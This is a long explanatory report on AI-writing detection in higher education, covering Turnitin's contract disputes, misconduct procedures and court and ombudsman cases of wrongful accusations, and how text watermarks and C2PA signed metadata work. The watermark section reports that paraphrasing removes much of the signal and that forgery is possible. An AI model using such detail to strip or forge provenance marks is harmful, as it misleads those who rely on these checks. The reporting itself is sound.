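Turnitin has since told universities that it will make no change before 1 September 2027 and will redraft the terms with UCISA, an association that supports British universities' use of technology. Queen's University in Canada expects at least 30 days' notice of any change (Reilly, 2026, *Turnitin proposal to train AI on student work draws criticism*). Universities obtained the delay in a day by acting together, and students probably couldn't have obtained it on their own.

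The University of Southampton still announced in August that it wouldn't renew its Turnitin contract beyond 2026–27, because Turnitin intended to return to the changes the following year. It told staff not to use Turnitin for any course starting on or after 14 September. Newcastle followed, also citing the possible use of student and staff data for AI.

Turnitin denies training generative AI on student work. A spokesperson told Times Higher Education that the company trains only a classifier, which recognises likely AI-written text and produces no text itself (Luckhurst, 2026, *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount*). In August the company denied using student work to train Clarity, its writing environment, which includes an AI assistant, but said it might use anonymised submissions to improve its detection and assessment tools.

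The denial and the proposed terms are compatible because the denial covers generative models, while the terms would have covered AI tools in general. Dickinson also points out that having "no plans" to use essays in this way is not a contractual promise, and that anonymising an essay protects the student's privacy but doesn't determine who may copy it.

Turnitin needs to explain what the new wording would add. It could reasonably argue that training its detector on student essays helps honest students, because a detector makes fewer false accusations when it has been trained on writing like theirs. But the best examples of human writing are essays from before ChatGPT, since nobody can be sure which later ones are human. Turnitin already holds those older essays, and its existing terms for users outside the European Union grant it a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use papers to provide its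 services and improve their quality.

Chris Caren, Turnitin's chief executive, admits that the company communicated the changes badly, but says some universities short of money are using the changes as an excuse not to renew, according to Times Higher Education's *Turnitin chief* (2026). His claim has some support. The University of Westminster is also leaving and didn't mention data in its statement. It said that Turnitin's text matching was largely ineffective against students' use of generative AI and that its AI detector risked false positives. The university will move all coursework to a plagiarism checker in Blackboard, a course system it already runs.

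Cost explains Southampton's timing less well, because the university stopped using Turnitin for new courses almost a year before the end of a contract it has already agreed to pay for. Leaving may not remove the papers students have already uploaded, if the perpetual licence applies to them.

### Who is responsible for a bad decision

The sellers have a reasonable defence. Turnitin warns customers not to treat its scores as proof. It doesn't know what the lecturer allowed, and it doesn't impose penalties. A lecturer who gives a zero because of a score has ignored that warning, and the university that employs the lecturer should be held responsible.

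But the seller also decides what the lecturer sees. It could replace the single percentage with a list of matches, as independent testers have recommended, or exclude quotations by default. Emily Ibarra, a student at Cal State Northridge, told the reporters that the green, yellow and red on a first similarity report looked like a grade for the quality of the writing. If lecturers and students keep misreading a report in the same way, another warning is unlikely to help much, and only the company can redesign the report.

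Only universities have any power to bargain with the supplier, since a student who must upload an essay to pass a course can't negotiate the terms. The University of Ottawa (2025) has published a contract clause that bars Turnitin from training its AI detector on submitted content unless certain conditions apply, including that the detector is enabled. York's rules limit the university's own licence over student work to examination, which includes sharing it with anti-plagiarism companies. Turnitin's terms go further, and York's health sciences students have to submit their final assignments through it. A university that makes a tool compulsory should at least check that the supplier's terms fit its own promises to students.

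Some administrators in the Cal State chancellor's office, at Cal State Northridge and in the Los Angeles community college district defend their institutions' Turnitin licences but don't use the software in the courses they teach. They may have good reasons, such as small classes, but their students avoid a risk that the institutions accept for other students. A sensible policy also doesn't protect students if nobody enforces it, as the cases at Washington State University showed.

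## How accusations were decided

Instructors at Washington State University kept bringing cases that rested only on a detector's result, and the hearing board rejected them. Other students have had to rely on an internal appeal, a complaints body or a court.

### What a fair procedure contains

Awdry (2026) describes the usual elements of the process for deciding an accusation in *Role-specific guide to promoting academic integrity, and managing and investigating academic misconduct*, written for Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA. The university tells the student in plain language what it thinks they did and which rule this breaks. It sends them all the evidence that the decision-maker will see, early enough for them to prepare an answer, and lets them bring a support person to the meeting. The decision-maker has no conflict of interest and explains how to appeal. Awdry adds that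 the decision-maker should learn about earlier misconduct only after reaching a finding, and should not treat the student's absence from the meeting as a sign of guilt.

The university has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that misconduct is more likely than not. This is a much lower standard than criminal courts use. Awdry wants stronger evidence when the possible penalty is more serious.

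This standard protects students from detector errors less than it seems to. In the earlier example where 2 per cent of essays were AI-written and the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the honest ones, 63 per cent of flags were correct. A panel could punish every flagged student because each had probably cheated, although more than a third would be innocent. In the example where the rules allowed students to polish their prose with AI, only 35 per cent of flags were cases of misconduct, so the panel would have to clear every flagged student. A real panel can't tell which example it resembles, because nobody knows the base rate. Awdry's separate rule that a detector's result should not be the only evidence against a student therefore matters more than the standard of proof.

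### What universities owe their students

Public universities in the United States are part of the state, so they are bound by constitutional due process. They normally have to give a student notice of the charge and a chance to answer it before imposing a serious penalty. Courts are much less willing to interfere with a grade than with a suspension, so a student whose lecturer simply gives a flagged essay a zero is less likely to succeed in court than one who is suspended.

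Private universities owe students mainly what they have promised them. In New York, a judge asks whether the university acted arbitrarily and whether it substantially followed its own rules. California requires a little more, because private schools there must also give students notice of the charges and an opportunity to respond, according to the law firm LCW in *Court rules that university must expunge record for student*. For serious cases, LCW recommends an appeal heard by someone who took no part in the original decision.

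Students in England and Wales can complain to the higher education ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The OIA applies the same principles to AI cases as to other misconduct. It examines whether the university followed its procedures and reached a reasonable decision, and it can recommend that the university reconsider. Complaining is free, whereas an American student who wants an outside review usually needs a lawyer. Australia has had a comparable body, the National Student Ombudsman, since 1 February 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025).

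### Rosenfeld at McGill

The best-known early dispute involved a student whom nobody had accused of copying. In the autumn of 2003, McGill University in Montreal was testing Turnitin on 1,400 students. Jesse Rosenfeld, a 19-year-old second-year student of international development, refused to upload economics assignments and handed in paper copies, which the instructor failed.

CAUT's *McGill student penalized for not using internet plagiarism service* reports Rosenfeld's objection that a private company would profit from the papers in its database. Rosenfeld also objected that the check presumed guilt. *Anti-plagiarism service sparks fight* (Keller, 2004) reports that Turnitin's founder, John Barrie, replied by comparing the service to football referees making sure that everybody plays by the same rules.

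Barrie's argument was stronger for text matching, because the software checks everyone and a flagged student can respond to a match. Rosenfeld's objection applies much better to AI-text detectors.

Rosenfeld's appeal reached an associate dean, who offered to have McGill mark the original assignments if Rosenfeld wrote a ten-page paper on research methods. Rosenfeld refused, and in January 2004 a committee of the university's Senate ruled that McGill would mark the assignments anyway.

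That December the Senate accepted text-matching software as a legitimate way to investigate plagiarism, but on the principle that no course should require students to submit their work to it, according to the McGill Reporter's *Senate*. Rosenfeld's success set no legal precedent, and the American high school students who later challenged the same service in court lost.

### The Australian Catholic University

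The ABC News investigation *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) cites internal documents showing nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals at the Australian Catholic University (ACU) in 2024. About 90 per cent of them were related to AI.

Madeleine, a nursing student, received an email during her final-year placement asking her to explain in writing why her work might have been flagged. The university took six months to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes contributed to her missing out on a graduate job. A paramedic student whose essay scored 84 per cent submitted dozens of pages of evidence. When the student asked for the university's evidence, it sent a copy of the essay that matched the AI report but lacked the highlighting. Integrity officers also asked students for handwritten notes and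 internet search histories, though the university says it has ended this practice.

Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the ABC's figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, that it immediately dismissed any case resting only on Turnitin's detector, and that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI. Emails and documents obtained by the ABC suggest that staff regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone.

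The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If only 10 per cent of referrals did not involve AI, and those produced half of the confirmed breaches, then at most 20 per cent of all referrals ended in a confirmed breach. Either the ABC's 90 per cent is too high, or most referrals ended without a confirmed breach, or many AI referrals ended in a finding of a different breach. Bergin's interviews can't settle this, because students who feel wronged are more likely to talk to a reporter, and the university would not say how many students it had wrongly accused.

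*Over a Dozen Universities Using AI to Catch AI in Cheating Cases* (Bergin, 2025) shows why the number of misconduct findings may be a poor guide to guilt. Beth, a student at the University of Melbourne, said the university twice offered her what amounted to a plea bargain. She accepted the first, a four-mark deduction, because she was too scared to keep arguing. The second would have let her avoid a formal finding by rewriting an essay that a detector had flagged, but she left her degree instead. The university would not comment on whether it encouraged students to admit wrongdoing. An innocent student who faces months of delay and a possible fail has good reason to accept a small penalty, and the university may then count the case as a success for the detector.

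### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby, who has autism, enrolled in 2024 at Adelphi University, a private university in Garden City, New York, through a support programme for students with conditions like his. That November he submitted a history essay he had written with help from one of the programme's tutors. The lecturer, Micah Oelze, ran it through Turnitin, which scored it as 100 per cent AI-generated. Oelze gave the essay a zero.

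The two met on 20 November. The Nassau County Supreme Court's *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026) records two accounts of the meeting. According to Newby, Oelze asked whether he had written the essay with Grammarly, a writing assistant with generative features, and he denied it. Oelze reported that Newby denied that AI had fabricated the essay but said he had used Grammarly. Oelze filed a violation report that day. Newby objected in writing and said that two other detectors his parents had tried put the chance of AI writing at 0 per cent.

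On 3 December the academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, told Newby that Oelze had found him responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or lose the ability to register for courses. The next day Oelze wrote to Newby in some surprise. He had expected Lacombe's office to look at the file and make its own decision, but the system seemed to hold students responsible by default unless they contested the claim again, which he advised Newby to do. Newby appealed on 5 December. Lacombe rejected the appeal two days later, writing that a group of faculty had found that Oelze's evidence met their standards.

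In January 2026 Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to expunge it from Newby's record. She held that Oelze's email had undermined the accusation, which left the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". Adelphi had also broken its own rules. Its code of conduct entitled Newby to an adviser and a meaningful opportunity to be heard, but he never got an adviser, and Lacombe did not consider the other two detector results. Lacombe had also ruled on the appeal against his own decision. Adelphi argued that its separate academic integrity code governed the case, but the judge found nothing in the conduct code that excluded plagiarism.

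American courts rarely overturn such decisions. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the exception in Newby's case to the type of dispute, which was about what had happened rather than what counts as a violation. The judge did not rule on whether Newby had written the essay unaided or whether Turnitin's detector works. She faulted Adelphi for ignoring two results from other detectors, because its own rules required it to weigh what Newby submitted. Those results are still weak evidence, since a student's parents picked them and anyone can try tools until one gives the desired answer.

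The judgment comes from the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, so other courts need not follow it. Few students could afford a case like Newby's. EdScoop reported that his family spent more than $100,000 on legal costs contesting a sanction that consisted of a workshop.

### Michigan and Houston

A student at the University of Michigan, a public university, has brought the constitutional claim that Newby could not. The university found that she had used AI without permission to write course papers, put her on disciplinary probation and made her write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She sued on 9 February 2026, alleging that the university had violated her right to due process and two federal disability laws. She says she has anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and that readers could mistake writing traits linked to her disabilities for signs of AI use.

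On 28 July Judge Laurie Michelson refused to let the student sue as "Jane Doe", in a ruling that the law professor Eugene Volokh excerpts on his blog at Reason, an American magazine. The student had argued that tying her name to alleged dishonesty and to her mental health would do lasting harm. The judge found this fear speculative and outweighed by the presumption that court proceedings are open. She did not decide whether the university had treated the student fairly. But the ruling means that students who sue to clear their names may first have to be publicly linked to the accusation.

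Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that a senior at the University of Houston-Downtown received an F after being accused of submitting AI-generated work, then won an internal appeal. Another student there started the petition *TurnItOff* after getting a zero for a 400-word assignment that a detector had flagged as entirely AI-generated. By that student's account, the professor would not discuss the work and said the only option was to report a violation and let the student appeal. Under that process, nobody properly examines the evidence until after the student has been penalised.

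### Cases the institution won

Universities tend to win when they have evidence beyond a score. In one case, a student told examiners during a viva (an oral examination) that they had used AI to help write their dissertation. They had not disclosed this on the university's AI declaration form, and they already knew the rules from an earlier misconduct case. The university considered the admission, the student's draft notes and their written and oral answers before giving a zero. The OIA rejected the student's complaint that they had got no credit for honesty, finding the procedure fair and the penalty proportionate.

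A Dubai court upheld a university's dismissal of a master's student for using AI in a thesis, citing fabricated references (Ali, 2026, *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*). A fabricated reference is evidence that both sides can check. By contrast, the Supreme Court of Tatarstan, in Russia, confirmed that a university had acted unlawfully when it expelled a linguistics student on suspicion of using AI for her final thesis, according to the legal news agency РАПСИ (2026, *Суд признал незаконным отчисление студентки из-за подозрений в использовании ИИ*).

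Students also lose because courts leave such matters to universities. Texas A&M University suspended a student for two years, and in January 2020, before anyone sold AI-text detectors, the student failed to revive a contract claim against the director of the university's honour system (Little, 2020, *Texas A&M student accused of cheating loses lawsuit against honors dept employee*).

Dartmouth College's provost, Santiago Schnell, who resigned in October 2026, was the most senior person to lose a post after an AI detector flagged their writing. The flag led to an inquiry by a faculty committee, which found that he had used AI to alter the writing meaningfully and had not been forthcoming about it (Williams, 2026, *Dartmouth provost resigns after AI detector flags his writing*).

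Outside universities, there may be no procedure for deciding accusations. Duke (2026) reports in *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* that a PhD student at Southern Methodist University in Texas lost the deal after an editor accused him of using AI to write parts of the book.

### A score treated as proof

In 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University-Commerce pasted students' assignments into ChatGPT, instead of using an AI detector, and asked whether it had written them. ChatGPT has no record of what it wrote for other people, so its answer was worthless. According to an email to the class, which was posted online and reported by the radio station KPEL, the instructor had run each of the last three assignments through ChatGPT twice. The university later said that nobody had failed the class or been barred from graduating over this, and that some students had received a temporary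 "incomplete" while the instructor looked into their work.

Other cases are harder to spot because the university adds a step that doesn't really test the score. The OIA published several in July 2025. In one, from the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), Turnitin had flagged an international student's assignment, and the university called the student to a viva. The student said they had looked up synonyms on Google because they were not a native English speaker. The panel treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase, although the transcript contained none. It didn't ask for drafts, as the university's procedures required, or consider whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA partly upheld the complaint but let a separate finding of collusion stand, because the student had received more help from another person than the proofreading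 policy allowed.

Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, sees this as part of a wider unfairness to international students. The published cases can't show how widespread it is, because the OIA hears only from students who complain and then chooses which cases to summarise. The tests described earlier suggest that newer detectors are about as accurate on non-native speakers' unaided writing as on anyone else's, but the university had not looked at any evidence on this before it decided.

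### Asking students to prove a negative

The OIA's *Casework note* places the burden of proof on the university. In practice, the burden often shifts to the student as soon as they are accused. A University of Melbourne student told UMSU, the students' union, that the hearing consisted of a single question, whether they knew of any reason their writing might have come up as AI-generated. Nobody can answer that without knowing how the detector works. The student was also told that they knew as well as the panel did how unreliable the technology was. The university dropped the allegation a week later.

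Solicitors Journal's *AI in universities* advises students in Britain to keep drafts, notes and version histories, and some universities now give the same advice. As early as 2003, the University of Toronto let students refuse Turnitin if they handed in rough drafts and an annotated bibliography instead.

Drafts help an innocent student who has them, and the OIA encourages universities to ask for them. But it is unfair for a panel to count a lack of drafts as evidence of guilt, and the University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) rules this out. Drafts alone don't prove innocence, since people can fake a version history.

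Good drafts help a student only if the panel considers them. A postgraduate whose essay contained false references gave the university earlier versions of the essay and the correct sources, and explained that they had muddled the references. The university still treated the false references as a strong sign of AI use and didn't explain why the student's evidence hadn't persuaded it. After the OIA raised concerns, the university offered to reconsider the case.

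### Evidence nobody can examine

The OIA tells universities to give accused students all relevant evidence, including detector reports. But the student, the lecturer and the panel can't learn from an AI-detection report why the software flagged the essay, and they can't question the software as they could a witness.

Mark Bassett, who is responsible for academic integrity and AI at Charles Sturt University in Australia, argues that detectors' outputs are unverifiable and their use "often procedurally unfair" (Future Campus, *AI Detection Flaws Reviewed*, 2025). Panels also accept plenty of other evidence that they can't fully check, such as a marker's opinion, but a student can ask a marker for reasons and challenge them. In Newby's case, one tool gave 100 per cent and two gave 0 per cent, and nobody at Adelphi could have worked out from the reports which was right.

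Some universities withhold even evidence they could share. In one complaint the OIA upheld, a student went into a viva without seeing any of the material against them. The student said afterwards that they had forgotten much of the work because so much time had passed, and that they had used Grammarly believing the rules allowed it. The university had asked only about the subject, not how the student had worked, and dismissed the appeal because "the grounds had not been met".

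### Reviews that repeat the score

Turnitin and the regulators tell universities to have a person review the result. This helps only if the person looks at something other than the score. Bassett and colleagues, whom the University of Sydney cites, warn that a lecturer who has seen a flag may go looking for perfect grammar or formulaic phrases and find them, since both are common in human writing too. The lecturer then believes there are two pieces of evidence when there may be only one, because the same features could have caused the flag.

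A better review uses evidence that doesn't depend on the score. Awdry's examples include instructions to a chatbot left in the text, references that don't exist and messages ordering the work from someone else. Talking to the student about the content can also help. Awdry thinks a university has enough for a finding if it has reasonable cause, based in evidence, to think the student did not do the work, and the student can't answer questions about it. The OIA adds that panels should allow for how long ago the student finished the work.

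Even a careful review can go wrong if the student can't take part in it. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes a university panel that engaged with an autistic student's essay and compared it with their other work, but didn't show the student all of that work or properly consider their notes and planning. The software had also flagged an earlier essay that the university agreed the student had written without AI. The student took this as a sign that the detector was biased against their style, which is plausible because a detector's errors can fall repeatedly on the same writers. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university found no misconduct when it reconsidered the case.

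### Universities that switched detectors off

ACU turned off Turnitin's AI indicator on 17 March 2025, at first as a pilot, and kept the similarity reports, according to its *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025). The university had found the indicator ineffective, and internal documents show that it had known about problems for more than a year. Vanderbilt and Washington State could draw on their own estimates of false flags. According to Token Runner's collection of such policies, *Detectors Out* (2026), Yale's teaching centre doesn't endorse detection software, and Cornell thinks detection is unlikely to provide a workable solution. The University of Wisconsin-Madison decided not to offer a university-wide detection tool, and the University of Sydney never gave its staff one.

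Many other universities still use detectors. Bergin confirmed that more than a dozen Australian universities used them in October 2025, and some experts put the number closer to 30 of the country's 43. TEQSA allows the tools but advises against relying on them alone, and has no list of who uses them. All the universities that Bergin confirmed said they never used AI detection as the only evidence. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* argues that critics often have poor free tools in mind and wrongly assume that a high score leads automatically to an allegation. The independent tests described earlier support the first point, because the best commercial tools are far more accurate than the early ones. But the problems that Beth and the UMSU student described arose after the score, and greater accuracy doesn't fix them.

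### Without a tool, intuition

The strongest reason to keep a detector is that lecturers will still suspect students without one. Newby's case involved a detector, but Newsday reported that Adelphi had also considered his essay "too advanced" for a first-year student. He attributed its style to his disabilities and the tutoring he received for them.

Research suggests that lecturers often fail to recognise AI-written text. In a study by Fleckenstein and colleagues, as summarised by the University of Sydney, experienced educators correctly identified only 38 per cent of AI-written texts and were overconfident in their judgements. Scarfe and colleagues covertly submitted AI-written answers to take-home exams at a British university, and markers missed 94 per cent of them. Kofinas and colleagues found that some markers, suspecting AI use, lowered the marks of genuine student work for being "too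 perfect".

Most of these errors are misses, which harm no innocent student. But according to Washington State's memo, as Token Runner quotes it, even experts can mistake human writing for AI in 4 per cent of cases or more. Turnitin puts its own false-positive rate below 1 per cent. If both figures are roughly right, a university that replaces a good detector with its lecturers' instincts could accuse more honest students, unless the lecturers also become more reluctant to accuse.

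Complaints continued at ACU after it switched off the tool. The university still gives lecturers guides to the features of AI writing, and in September 2025 a student complained online of an accusation over a patient's heart rate, which can hardly be phrased in more than one way. TEQSA's advice is also mixed. Awdry lists a marker's "general suspicions" among the possible indicators of misconduct, though only as a reason to look further. *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (Lodge, Bearman and colleagues, 2025), which TEQSA commissioned, calls it "all but impossible" to detect AI use with certainty. Misconduct panels don't need certainty, but Lodge and colleagues conclude that universities should put their effort into redesigning assessment instead of detection.

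Lodge and colleagues describe three options, which are to allow AI within set limits, to set tasks where its use doesn't matter, or to supervise students directly. They warn that allowing any AI use usually amounts to allowing it for the whole task. At the University of Sydney, lecturers may no longer ban AI in unsupervised assignments, and supervised assessments have to show whether students have learned the material. Students must acknowledge any AI they use, and markers should assume that students who mention none used none. This removes most occasions for an accusation, but it also lets students conceal AI use in unsupervised assignments with little risk, which is tolerable only if the supervised assessments are good enough. Supervised assessments take staff time, and Lodge and colleagues caution that relying too heavily on exams may leave universities unable to assess more complex abilities.

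## How watermarks and signed metadata work

A text watermark is possible because a language model often has several good options for its next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that starts "The weather today was cold and". A model would hardly ever continue with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, and normally a random number determines which one it writes. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead.

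Readers see no difference, because the provider adds nothing to the text and uses the key only to choose between words that make sense. But someone with the key can check whether each word choice fits it. Text that a person wrote without the key will fit about as often as chance predicts. The model's text will fit more often, and over a few hundred words chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game feels just as random, but anyone who knows pi can check the list of moves afterwards.

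### SynthID-Text

Google's Gemini has used a watermarking method called SynthID-Text since 2024, and Claude now uses a version of it. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., *Nature*, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, explains how the method picks each word.

The program combines the key with the last four tokens (words or word fragments) to produce a number called a seed. It uses the seed to give every possible next word a score of 0 or 1. The scores look like coin tosses, but the same key and tokens always produce the same scores. The program then draws candidate words using the model's own probabilities and pairs them off. In each pair, a word that scored 1 beats a word that scored 0, and ties are broken at random. The program pairs the winners again with a new set of scores, and repeats this until one word is left. Most of the experiments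 used 30 rounds.

A single round with two candidates shows why the watermark doesn't change how often the model uses each word. Suppose the model would choose "overcast" 60 per cent of the time and "grey" 40 per cent. The program draws "overcast" twice in 36 per cent of cases, "grey" twice in 16 per cent, and one of each in 48 per cent. When the two words differ, the random scores decide between them, so each wins half the time. "Overcast" therefore appears 36 + 24 = 60 per cent of the time, the same as without the watermark.

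The winning word still scores 1 more often than chance. If both draws are the same word, it scores 1 half of the time. If they differ, the winner scores 1 unless both words scored 0, which makes the probability three-quarters. Overall, the chosen word scores 1 in 62 per cent of cases (0.52 × 50 + 0.48 × 75), instead of the 50 per cent expected by chance. If the model had been 99 per cent sure of "overcast", the figure would be 50.5 per cent, and the word would give almost no evidence of the watermark.

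Google tested whether watermarking affects quality by serving watermarked answers to some Gemini users and unmarked answers to others. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 per cent and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02 per cent, and neither difference was statistically significant. Google published only the totals from its own test, but *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports a similar result from an independent test of the open-source version. That test compared marked and unmarked answers from two openly available models. A separate AI judge called most pairs a tie and preferred the marked answer in about half of the rest.

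### Claude's version

When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, many users objected that it would make Claude's code worse. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version and found little support for this. With one model, 61.8 per cent of watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4 per cent of unwatermarked ones. With the other, the figures were 60.7 and 63.8 per cent.

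Anthropic at first meant the watermark for new models but has since added it to older ones, back to Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, though support for some of them is still incomplete. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic says it has no durable way to limit it to one region. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, doubts that worldwide use is technically necessary, since the watermark acts only while the model is writing and needs no retraining. One reader replied that a provider can't know where a text will end up.

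Anthropic also says that the watermark can't identify a user, an organisation or a chat, and this is true of the published method. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could give each customer a separate key and trace a text by trying the keys in turn. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether it was doing this, so users have to trust its statement.

### A worked test

Suppose a detector checks 200 word choices in an essay, and each has a 50 per cent chance of matching the key if the text is unmarked. An unmarked essay should have about 100 matches. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually differs from 100, is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1.

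If the detector finds 130 fits, the essay is 30 above the expected number, which is 4.2 standard deviations. An unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 times, using the usual bell-curve approximation. (An exact count gives about 1 in 75,000.) For k fits out of T choices, the number of standard deviations is

z = (k − T/2) / (√T / 2)

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) uses this test for a simpler watermark. The key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the program makes the green words somewhat more likely. A text counts as marked if z is above 4, which for 200 choices means at least 129 green words. The false positive rate at that cut-off is about 3 in 100,000. SynthID-Text's detector relies on the same idea, but it averages the scores from all the rounds instead of counting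 single fits.

A watermark is easier to detect in a longer text. If a model's choices fit the key 65 per cent of the time, 200 choices give the 130 fits in the example. With only 50 choices, there would be about 32 or 33 fits, and about one unmarked text in 60 would have at least that many by luck. With 800 choices, z would be about 8.5, and luck could be ruled out.

### An error rate set in advance

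The calculation doesn't depend on how the author writes, because the key's scores are unrelated to style. A student with a small vocabulary is no more likely than a novelist to write text that fits the key. A style detector's false positive rate holds only for texts like those its makers tested, but a watermark's provider can choose a false positive rate and calculate the cut-off from it.

It can also choose a much lower rate. At 1 in 90,000, the 25,000 false flags in the earlier Turnitin example would shrink to about 280. With a rate that low, a watermark flag could be reliable even in a class where almost nobody used AI.

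Repeated text makes the calculation less reliable, because it assumes that every choice is a separate coin toss. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of "Barack Obama". If the key favours "Obama" after "Barack", every repetition counts as another fit. An honest essay that contains the name 30 times would then start with 30 certain fits and need only 100 from the other 170 choices to reach 130. The chance of that is about 1 in 90, compared with 1 in 90,000 without the repetition.

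*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that counting each repeated phrase only once brought the measured false positive rate back into line with the calculated one. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) tested earlier methods on a large scale and found that their cut-offs allowed far more false positives than intended when the target rate was very low. It offers stricter tests with guaranteed rates. Phrases that are common in ordinary language can still skew the results, so *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) recommends trying many keys on unmarked text and keeping one that gives the results the theory predicts.

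A badly chosen cut-off can undo the advantage. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, ran an open-source copy of SynthID-Text on 184 human-written texts that had been paraphrased by a model that adds no watermark, and the detector wrongly flagged 5.4 per cent of them. They used one fixed cut-off score for every text, so the result probably reflects the cut-off more than the watermark. Still, it shows that a watermark detector does not necessarily have a tiny error rate.

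According to Nemecek and colleagues, no provider has published how its detector is calibrated. A provider can set the error rate in advance, but lecturers and students currently can't find out what rate Anthropic or Google has chosen. *Watermarking* (2026) proposes that auditors check detectors against separate limits for attributing a text to a provider that didn't produce it and for clearing a text that the provider did produce.

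### What the detector misses

Short, factual and highly predictable texts mainly cause missed detections. Anthropic's example is "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where only "Mathematica" can follow, so there is no word choice for the watermark to influence. The same applies to passages a model reproduces from memory.

Nemecek and colleagues set the detector for the open-source SynthID-Text to a 1 per cent false positive rate. It caught 39 per cent of watermarked prose passages of 200 tokens and between 56 and 59 per cent of those with 400. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had caught 98.4 per cent of 200-token texts at a far stricter cut-off. However, their watermark pushed an older model quite strongly towards a favoured set of "green" words, which distorts its usual word choices, whereas SynthID-Text in its usual configuration does not. A provider that wants the watermark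 to leave quality unchanged has to accept a weaker signal.

The detector barely worked on code, scoring 0.55 with one model and 0.57 with the other on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, because the model had so few real choices, and most of the rest were short. A lecturer marking programming assignments can therefore expect little help from it.

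These figures come from small open models and a basic detector, and Claude's detector may do better. It could also do worse, since Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word, which leaves less room for a watermark. They found that SynthID-Text worked consistently across languages, but Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations of watermarks in 11 languages that found uneven results.

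Google's released detector can return "uncertain" for doubtful cases, as well as "watermarked" and "not watermarked". That represents those cases more accurately than a forced yes or no, but a misconduct panel would need to know that "uncertain" doesn't mean "probably watermarked".

Rewriting often removes a text watermark. In a study that Tamim and Khan cite, detection of SynthID-Text fell from 99.8 to 49.8 per cent after moderate paraphrasing. In their own small test, the detector missed 58 of 59 rewritten versions of texts it had previously detected. Dathathri and colleagues also list forgery as a known weakness, meaning that someone could put a provider's watermark on text its model did not generate, but they don't report how often this succeeds.

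### Signed metadata

Signed metadata is attached to a file without changing its content. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation. C2PA calls its records Content Credentials.

When someone takes a picture, the camera writes statements about it, such as which camera took it, and adds a small preview. It also calculates cryptographic hashes of the picture, which are numbers computed from the file's data. They are like the fingerprints in text-matching software, but even a tiny change to the picture gives a different number. The camera lists the statements and hashes in a "claim", signs the claim with a private key, and stores the whole record inside the image file.

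A checking tool later recalculates the hashes and compares them with the ones in the record. If they differ, the picture has changed since it was signed. The tool then checks the signature against the signer's certificate, which a certificate authority issues, much as it does for secure websites. The signer is usually the company that makes the camera or program, not the person using it.

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three possible results of checking a file's credentials. "Valid" means the record and the file are intact, although C2PA may not recognise the signer. "Trusted" means the signer is also on C2PA's list. The third result is that the tool found no credentials.

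Even a trusted signature doesn't prove that the statements in the record are true, as C2PA (2025) stresses. If a photographer enters the wrong town in the description before the software signs it, the signature will still be valid. An AI company's record that a picture is AI-generated is more convincing, since the company has little reason to make that up.

The record is easy to lose, often by accident. A screenshot creates a new file without the record. Converting or re-saving the file in a program that doesn't support the standard can remove the record or change the data so that the hashes no longer match. Social media platforms routinely do this when they resize pictures. A program that supports the standard preserves the history by adding a new record that refers to the old one.

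C2PA's solution is to keep a copy of the record elsewhere and use the content to find it. The link can be a watermark in the picture or a fingerprint calculated from the pixels or sound, like those music apps use to recognise songs. Fingerprinting finds near matches as well as exact ones, so C2PA recommends that a person review any record found this way. Lecturers are advised to review similarity reports for the same reason.

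C2PA advises users to be cautious with files whose credentials are missing or invalid. That makes sense for invalid credentials but is too broad for missing ones, because it is still common for a genuine photograph to have none. By 14 May 2026, only 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance tests, though other products use the standard without having passed.

### Images, video and sound

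Programs can also watermark pictures and recordings by making changes that people don't notice. Computing's *Google open sources SynthID AI watermarking toolkit* reports that SynthID, the family of tools that includes SynthID-Text, covers images, audio and video as well as text. According to *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026), Google and OpenAI both use SynthID for the images their models generate.

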